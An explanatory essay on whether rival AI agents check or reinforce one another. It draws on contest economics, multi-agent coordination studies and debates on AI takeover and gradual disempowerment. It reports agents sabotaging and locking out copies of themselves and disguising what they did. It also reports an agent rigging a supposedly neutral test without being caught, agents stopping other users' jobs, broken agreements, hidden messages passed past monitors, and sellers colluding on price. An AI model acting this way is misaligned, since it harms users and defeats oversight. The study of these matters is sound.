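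The firm's higher business score doesn't prove that it was more effective at getting whatever it aimed for. The researchers designed the software tasks so that no program could do best on both business and ethics, so a firm could gain on one by giving up some of the other. The ethical result is more useful to a company that plans to deploy such agents, because a company that tested only one copy of Opus 4.1 would have thought a whole firm of them much safer than it was.

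## Do agents with opposed goals cancel each other out?

The agents in those simulated firms all worked for the same client. When agents want opposite things, their efforts might cancel in practice, as in a tug-of-war where ten units of strength one way and eight the other leave a net two. Yudkowsky's bits can't cancel like this, because they are never negative.

Suppose one reservoir keeper wants the water at 8 feet, another wants it at 2, and each has a pump. They may pump equally hard against each other, so that the level doesn't change. They may waste so much electricity that both end up worse off than if neither had pumped. One may win by locking the other out of the pump house. Or they may agree on a level and switch off the pumps.

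The keepers' efforts appear to cancel only when the water level stands still, and even then they pay for electricity and wear out their pumps. Their efforts can also reinforce each other. Suppose that every hour each keeper moves the water 10 percent of the way toward the level they want. At 5 feet, the keeper who wants 8 feet adds 0.3 feet and the one who wants 2 feet removes 0.3, so the level stays the same. If rain then raises the water to 6 feet, the first adds 0.2 feet and the second removes 0.4, so the level falls by 0.2 feet, a fifth of the way back to 5. Together they hold the water at 5 feet, which neither wants, twice as strongly as either alone would hold it at their preferred level.

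### Spending to win

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock analyzed contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize, and each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. Companies lobbying for a license are a typical example. If the license is worth V, a company that spends x while its rivals together spend Y can expect to gain

Vx / (x + Y) − x

Another dollar is worth spending as long as it raises the company's expected winnings by more than a dollar. The company should therefore stop where VY / (x + Y)² = 1. If n equal companies all reason this way, Y is (n − 1)x, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and

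total spending = V(n − 1) / n

Two companies competing for a license worth $100 million spend $25 million each, using up half its value. Ten companies spend $9 million each, using up 90 percent. In both cases, each company has the same chance of winning as if they had all spent one dollar, so the effects of their spending on who wins cancel exactly, even though the costs add up.

This result assumes that the companies are equally effective, value the license equally, choose their spending at the same time and care only about expected profit. It also assumes that they can't get their money back and that their spending benefits nobody else. If Boeing and Airbus compete by designing better aircraft, airlines benefit, so much of the spending isn't wasted.

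The waste also depends on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that when each rival's chance is proportional to their spending raised to a power τ, total spending is τ times the figure above, up to the full value of the prize. With τ = 1.5, two rivals use up 75 percent of the prize and three use up all of it. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) points out that Tullock's own tables include cases in which the rivals together spend more than the prize is worth. That can't be a stable outcome for rational rivals, because each would do better by staying out.

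Other changes to the model affect waste in different ways. In Tullock's basic contest, the wasted share doesn't depend on the size of the prize, but *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that it can grow with the prize if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected spending always stays below the value of the prize in contests made up of a series of battles between two sides. This is partly because a side that has fallen behind has less to gain from fighting on.

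Unequal strength reduces the waste too. Suppose that each dollar from company A is as effective as ten dollars from company B. By the same kind of calculation, each spends about $8.3 million, and A wins ten times out of eleven. Together they use up 17 percent of the license's value, compared with 50 percent for equal companies. So equally matched rivals waste the most, even though their strengths should cancel most completely.

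Two equal companies would do better to toss a coin for the license and spend nothing. Each could then expect $50 million, twice as much as from competing. But if one company keeps to the deal, the other can break it and win the license for a dollar, so they need a way to enforce the agreement. If A is ten times as effective as B, A will refuse a fair coin toss, because it can expect about $83 million from competing. A's strength therefore affects the terms of a bargain even if A never spends anything.

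Nobody had published a comparison of language models with people in Tullock contests by May 2026, according to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026). In bargaining and cooperation games, the models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the predictions of game theory than people. But two models that followed game theory perfectly in a Tullock contest would together spend half the prize's value competing for it, so these results don't imply that models would waste little.

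### Losing without an opponent

Agents can also make one another worse off without competing for a prize. Suppose everyone in a town drives to work by one of two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, 30 if half do, and so on in proportion. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes driving. If half the drivers took the wide road instead, the average would fall to 45 minutes, but each driver on the wide road could save time by switching back.

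Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that this example is the worst case when the delay on every road rises in a straight line with traffic. Under that condition, drivers who each choose their own fastest route spend at most a third more time in total than they would under the best possible plan. The proof covers any road network and assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

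The loss has no general limit when delays can rise more steeply with traffic. If the time on the narrow road rose with the tenth power of its traffic, selfish drivers would still take 60 minutes, but the best plan would cut the average to about 17 minutes.

These drivers' separate choices undo much of what they could achieve, even though none of them wants to slow anyone down and, unlike the two keepers, they have no opposed goals to cancel out. The agents that flooded a shared queue with requests in Anthropic's tests had a similar problem, since each was only trying to get its own jobs done.

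### One agent each, or one for everyone

Most conflicts between users of AI agents are probably partial, like those between colleagues who share a budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios of this kind, in which several people with different requests depended on something that couldn't satisfy them all. In one arrangement, each person had their own agent, and the agents could exchange messages. In the other, a single agent, the coordinator, acted for everyone.

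The table shows how well two of Anthropic's models did in three of the four environments, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| What the users shared | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| A queue for software changes | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| A clinic's calendar | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

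In the fourth environment, personal assistants put together a group order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The shared budget caused the most trouble. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had a set of jobs to run overnight, and in one scenario they wanted 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million. Someone had to decide which jobs to drop, but many teams instead spent tokens on jobs that never finished.

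Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. Between teams of 4 and teams of 16, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. But the drop resembles the reduced effort of students who thought others were pulling the rope with them, even though these agents don't get tired.

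Some agents instead overrode their colleagues. Agents running OpenAI's models or Qwen stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. That makes sense if the alternative was to spread the budget so thinly that little got finished, but the researchers whose jobs were stopped may still have been worse off.

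Adding a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own, improved results at every team size. The lead helped even when it could only give advice. When Paliskara and colleagues also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams for four and eight users beat the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

But a lead needs to know which changes matter most. In the hardest version of the software queue, adding a lead without guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65 to 38 percent. When all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the least important change at the start, the score rose to 95 percent. Averaged over all queue scenarios, teams with this help scored 97 percent with both models and beat the coordinator, although the coordinator hadn't received the priorities.

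Conflicting goals don't account for the whole gap between teams and coordinators, because the coordinator also sees every user's request, while each agent in a team starts with only its own user's. In the clinic, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams got 93 percent of urgent cases right when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, close to the coordinator's 97 percent. When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams got 57 percent right and the coordinator 93 percent.

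More communication didn't reliably close the gap. In the clinic, where the agents shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without private messages (81 percent) than with them (70 percent). In the personal-assistant environment, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in its context when it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed attempts, 46 percent succeeded with no changes, and 73 percent succeeded with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Many of these users lost out because an agent acted before reading its messages, and a better ordering system would have helped them without changing the agents' goals.

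### Three languages for one program

Anthropic's 2026 report on multiagent systems describes a much sharper conflict. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to migrate the same program, each to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic gave them four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups: force, where one agent shut the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where they all agreed on a resolution; and runs that never settled.

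Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the most combative of the six models. They settled about 60 percent of their runs by force, according to a Business Insider article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each*. Dozens more never settled, so few ended in passivity or a truce. Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the test, reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. In many of the truces, the agents apologized, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide.

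The three agents in each run of this experiment were copies of one model with the same amount of time, so their strengths were about as equal as they could be. If opposed strengths cancelled, the runs should have produced standstills. Only the unsettled runs resembled a standstill, and in those the agents kept damaging one another's work. Small differences in timing can decide such a conflict. An agent that cuts off the others' access a minute before they try to do the same wins outright, even if it is no better at programming.

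A more capable model doesn't necessarily make peace sooner. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, but Anthropic found that more capable models can also use force more quickly. Sonnet 5 reached truces more often than Mythos Preview, which belongs to a more powerful class of models. In some of the Mythos 5 runs that count as truces, one agent had already locked the others out, then reversed this and negotiated. The losers couldn't have restored their access through programming skill, so the truce depended on the winner's willingness to give up its advantage, which the 98 percent figure alone doesn't show.

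The experiment pitted each model only against copies of itself. A strong model that faces a weaker one may have less reason to negotiate, just as company A had less reason to accept a coin toss. Copies of one model may also be unusually good at guessing what the others will accept.

Some of the bargains favored the agent that proposed the rules. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing measures for that reason. The others accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. The deal ended the sabotage, but the agents made it without asking those users.

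An agreement also has to hold when an agent could profit from breaking it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulation in which models ran competing vending machines for a year, with instructions to make more money than their rivals. Opus 5 earned a record average final balance of $11,182 and broke cooperative agreements with the other agents. Agents could write to the management, but every message got the same automatic reply, saying that the report "may or may not be acted upon". Nobody enforced the agreements, so Opus 5 could keep whatever it gained by breaking them.

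## Would many rival AIs be safer than one?

People who think many AIs would be safer than one take some comfort in broken agreements like Opus 5's, since AIs that can't rely on one another will find it hard to act together against humans.

The strongest version of the argument assumes that several companies and countries have powerful AIs with different goals. An AI that tried to seize control would face others that are about as capable and that would lose out if it succeeded. Those others could also spot tricks that no person would notice. An AI could therefore deceive its users only with help from the AIs that check its work, and dissimilar AIs would find it hard to conspire. While power stayed divided, people could bargain with several parties, as small countries do. The argument requires only that no AI or alliance of AIs can overpower everyone else. The AIs' efforts don't have to cancel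 out, and often they wouldn't.

The alternative to many rival AIs is what Bostrom calls a singleton. The definition quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

### Using AIs to check AIs

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued since 2019 that people could safely use superintelligent systems that they don't trust. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes dividing up any large task. Some AIs compete to propose plans, and people choose one with advice from other AIs that compete to find faults. Specialized agents carry out the steps, and others monitor the work and report back. This is safe only if the AIs don't conspire, so Drexler lists the conditions that affect whether they would.

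| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs |
| A plot that works even if some refuse | A plot that fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions that few can observe |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge |

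The second row can matter more than the first. Suppose each of twenty AIs independently has an 80 percent chance of joining a plot. If one honest AI can expose the plot, the plot succeeds only when all twenty join, which happens about 1 percent of the time. If any eleven are enough, it succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. Drexler's design therefore suits work such as reviewing a plan, where one critic can point out a flaw that people can confirm. It offers less protection once AIs run armies or power grids, because plotters there need only enough force to win.

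Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently capable AIs would find a way to cooperate. If twenty AIs much smarter than we are would all do better by working together than by informing on one another, he thinks it is hubris to expect that we could trap them into informing. Each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those that would do the same. People couldn't join in, because they can't predict the AIs well enough. He also points out that AIs built to catch one another's lies have to think about deception, and he would rather build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem.

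Drexler replies that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. That is correct, and nobody has proved that collusion is inevitable. But anyone who relies on a particular arrangement has to know that it prevents collusion.

Limited communication, for example, is hard to guarantee. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one model tried to send another a message hidden in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-2 couldn't do it, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 percent of the time and GPT-4 26 percent. The researchers told the models to hide the messages, so the experiment measured their ability to do it, not their inclination. But these are old models, and each was better at it than the one before.

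### A small push in the same direction

Because of instrumental convergence, even rival AIs may all seek resources and try to avoid being switched off. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much a shared tendency could matter.

Suppose each of N agents pushes the world with a strength of 1. Part of each push, of size a, points in a direction that all the agents share, such as away from human control. The rest points in a random direction at right angles to the shared one, so by Pythagoras its size is √(1 − a²). The shared parts add up to N × a. The random parts partly cancel, because on average only their squared sizes add, and together they come to about √(N(1 − a²)).

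| Agents | Shared push, a = 0.1 | Random push, a = 0.1 | Shared push, a = 0.3 | Random push, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 3,000 | 95 |

With a = 0.1, someone testing a single agent might not notice the shared tendency. But among 10,000 agents, it is ten times as strong as everything else combined, even if the agents don't communicate or know about one another.

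But agents that want the same kind of thing may be working toward different outcomes. If two AIs want the same power station, each is trying to bring about a world in which it owns the station and the other doesn't. The model counts their efforts as shared, though they may be almost completely opposed.

Suppose ten AIs and the public all own land, and each AI can seize one acre a year. If each AI takes equally from the ten other owners, it gains an acre and loses nine-tenths of one to its rivals, so most of the seizures cancel. The public loses one acre a year in total, the same as it would lose to a single AI. But if the AIs can defend their land and the public can't, all ten will take from the public, which then loses ten acres a year even though the AIs are still rivals. Their rivalry protects the public only if taking from it is no easier than taking from another AI, or if some of the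 AIs have a reason to defend the public.

### Sharing out a fixed amount of power

Formal work on power gives some support to the idea that capable agents have to compete for it. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, defined an agent's power as how well it could do, on average, across the goals it might have. Jacob Stavrianos extended this definition to several players in a project Turner supervised. In this version, a player's power is how well it could do with its best response to what the others are doing.

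Stavrianos proved that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' combined power is at least that total. The two are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first scores 1 point if they match, and the second scores 1 if they don't. If both always choose heads, the first player wins every time and has a power of 1. But the second could win every time by switching to tails, so it also has a power of 1, and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than half a point, so each has a power of 1/2 and the total falls to 1. The extra power came from each player's chance to exploit the other's mistakes. Among players that make no mistakes, one can gain power only if another loses it.

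This doesn't determine who loses. Suppose three players divide a cake by majority vote and get a third each if no division has a majority. If two of them vote to split the cake between themselves, neither can get more by changing its vote, and the third can't change the outcome. This is a Nash equilibrium with powers of ½, ½ and 0, which add up to 1, as equal shares would. If the third player is humanity and the other two are AIs, power is as scarce as Stavrianos says, but the AIs have still combined to leave us with none.

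Real conflicts also usually aren't constant-sum. Suppose that people will switch off two AIs unless the AIs work together to stop them, and that each AI cares only about controlling the world, which it values at 1. If they do nothing, each gets 0. If they overpower people and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, so they have a reason to cooperate even though their plans for the world have nothing in common. That reason disappears only if each AI thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as its own would be good. However, this calculation doesn't rule out that one of the AIs might do better by siding with people against the other.

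*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cautions that an agent may want power, in the sense of being able to achieve many different goals, in order to help people. Theorems about power in this sense therefore don't by themselves show that AIs will disempower anyone. But an AI can do harm even while loyally serving its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyzes an assistant that gives one person more control over the future and leaves a bystander with less. The bystander's net loss is the control they lose through the assistant's trade-offs, minus any they gain from its other effects. So a world of loyal AIs could still be bad for people who don't have one.

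*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures a person's power in bits, and for fully rational players the bits from several independent games add up. This is a sum over games, like adding the bits of optimization from separate tasks, and it gives no rule for adding the power of several players in the same game.

### Would several powers last?

In a draft paper, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein tentatively conclude that a multipolar scenario would be safer than one dominant AI. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single dominant AI would then have only a 10 percent chance of being friendly, but in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be friendly, and people might survive as part of a coalition. The philosophers acknowledge that constant warfare among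 AIs could kill bystanders, which could reverse their conclusion.

The argument depends on the AIs being independent. If each has a 10 percent chance of being friendly, the chance that none of 100 independent AIs is friendly is about 1 in 38,000. If all 100 are copies of one model, that chance is 90 percent. AIs from different companies may be closer to copies than to independent AIs, given how often their models make the same mistakes. Having more AIs also makes it more likely that one is an aggressor. If each of 100 independent AIs has a 1 percent chance of attempting a takeover, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that a single AI with nothing to lose by seizing power would be enough to make some conflict unavoidable.

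Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask whether several powers would survive long enough for any of this to matter. In their simplest model, the first powerful AI attacks all potential rivals as soon as it can, and an attack permanently disempowers anyone without a defense. The first AI ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defense time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 3. A rival that is 15 days behind is ready on day 18 and survives. A rival that is 60 days behind is too late. How quickly AIs become powerful makes no difference in this model, as long as it takes each of them equally long.

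The two philosophers prefer a world of many AIs, but they also give reasons to expect a world with one. They provisionally expect the lag to be longer than the attack time, and defenses to take longer than attacks. One reason is that an attacker needs to find only one security flaw. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender will have fixed the flaw the attacker found only one time in ten. With much more investment, the defender might find all ten, and the advantage could shift to the defender. Bostrom likewise argued in *Superintelligence* that a world with several powers could later turn into a singleton if one of them pulled ahead.

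Dividing power might make AIs less eager to seize it, though. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that an AI that needs many allies to take over has to share the gains with them, so it has less reason to try.

### Losing control without a takeover

The danger discussed so far comes from AIs that decide to take power. Other writers think people could lose control even if no AI tries to take it, in which case having AIs watch one another for signs of a plot wouldn't help much.

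Bostrom described how competition could push wages down if companies can copy digital workers cheaply. Wages could fall to the cost of running a copy, which may be far below what a person needs to live. People who own property might do very well for a while, and everyone else would depend on them or on the state.

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a longer story. Companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that hold back lose business. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, until their "production web" needs nothing from anyone outside it. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so harm is hard to prove in court. By the time people realize the companies aren't working toward human survival, everyone depends on them. The companies eventually use up resources that people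 need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. The ending is the same because competition drives the process, regardless of which company takes which step. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one member. Critch therefore thinks making each AI safe is not enough, and he also wants ways to reduce competitive pressure.

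Paul Christiano doubts that this could happen if each company's AI really served its owners. Such an AI could invest as efficiently as its rivals and still hand over the proceeds, and it would warn the board if the company was heading for disaster. Critch answers that boards would tell their AIs to stop checking in, because checking in is slow and competitors have stopped doing it. The boards might all want to slow down together but fail to arrange it. The two disagree mainly about how much a company has to give up to keep serving people, and whether AIs could negotiate a general slowdown. If it has to give up little, as Christiano thinks, competition doesn't force anyone to abandon human interests.

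*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from companies to culture and the state. It argues that institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60 percent of America's GDP, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. If AIs do the work, fund the state through taxes on their profits and enforce its laws, people keep their votes but lose much of the leverage that made governments respond to them.

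The economy, culture and the state already check one another, but Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why these checks may fail, which challenges the idea that divided power is safe. First, influence works in both directions, so a state can regulate companies, but companies can also lobby the state. Second, using one institution to fix a problem in another can move the problem elsewhere, as when a government supports people who have lost their jobs and they become dependent on it. Third, all three institutions have similar reasons to replace people with AI, so they may all fail at once.

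The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organize, strike or vote to stop it, and this could happen well before AI can replace them. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, which can ruin a bank even if the rumor that started it is false. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it. Jedlička's point about timing is good, since protest works best while employers and governments still need people. Early resistance makes the outcome harder to predict, but not necessarily better, because he expects serious conflict.

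In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith separated two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, where everyone would be better off spending less and so has a reason to negotiate. The second is that some values may be a handicap in any competition. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They would burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something else, even for making paperclips, wouldn't do this, so it would fall behind. It couldn't bargain with the locusts either, because burning resources is all they want.

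A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that defenders have the advantage in space, in which case agents with better values could keep what they hold, and we would lose perhaps 20 percent of the future's value to locusts. Nobody has evidence for a number like that. If defenders don't have the advantage, stopping the locusts might take a central authority strong enough to be dangerous itself.

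Carlsmith has also asked whether a balance of power would help if none of the AIs shared our values. He hasn't found a strong argument that it would, though many people feel that way. If one AI would fill the universe with paperclips, a hundred AIs might fill it with a hundred different things that are just as worthless to us.

### Sellers against their customers

Experimenters can't test most of this, but they can test whether competing AIs will act together at an outsider's expense. The usual test is a pricing game. Suppose each unit costs sellers $10 and customers will pay up to $20. The seller with the lowest price gets all the sales, and sellers tied for the lowest price split them equally. If everyone charges $20, n sellers each get 1/n of the profit. A seller that charges $19.99 gets nearly all the profit for one round, but then the others cut their prices to $10 and nobody makes a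 profit.

If sellers value each round's profit at δ times the profit of the round before, the high price holds as long as

(1/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

So two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and eight need 0.875. As Drexler says, collusion is harder with more sellers, but any number of sellers can sustain it if they are patient enough.

Anthropic ran a game of this kind with three to eight agents, each told to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers that undercut one another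 down to cost also end up with equal prices. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost these prices stayed.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) does measure this, comparing prices with those in the single-round Nash equilibrium. Two patient agents charged 22 percent more than the equilibrium price, three charged 36 percent more, four 11 percent and five only 3 percent. Collusion also broke down when language models faced an older kind of pricing program that couldn't interpret their signals. These results fit Drexler's conditions well, apart from the rise between two agents and three.

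Prices also depend on the agents' instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which one prompt emphasized long-run profit and another mentioned that lower prices can increase sales. Neither prompt suggested colluding, but both led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that agents given a prompt like the first can keep prices high even when all sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller gets every sale. Standard pricing algorithms usually compete prices down in that setting.

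Something similar may already have happened in a real market. According to Hammond and colleagues, when German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms around 2017, margins rose by 28 percent in areas with two stations and by 9 percent across all areas with competition.

So AIs can act together against a third party without sharing a goal or even communicating. This is good evidence against assuming that rivals will automatically protect outsiders, but much weaker evidence that AIs would join forces to take over the world. Anthropic's game met most of the conditions that make collusion easy. The sellers were few and similar, everyone could see every price, the sellers only had to settle on a price, and the customers couldn't fight back. A takeover would require secrecy, agreement on how to divide the gains, and a willingness to risk being shut down.

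One of Drexler's safeguards was present, though, since a single seller could have ruined the scheme by cutting its price. Sellers with the private channel still began colluding almost at once. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk but all betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. A company that counts on its AIs to inform on one another would have to test them in the job they will do, because the same kind of agent may cooperate in one game and defect in another.
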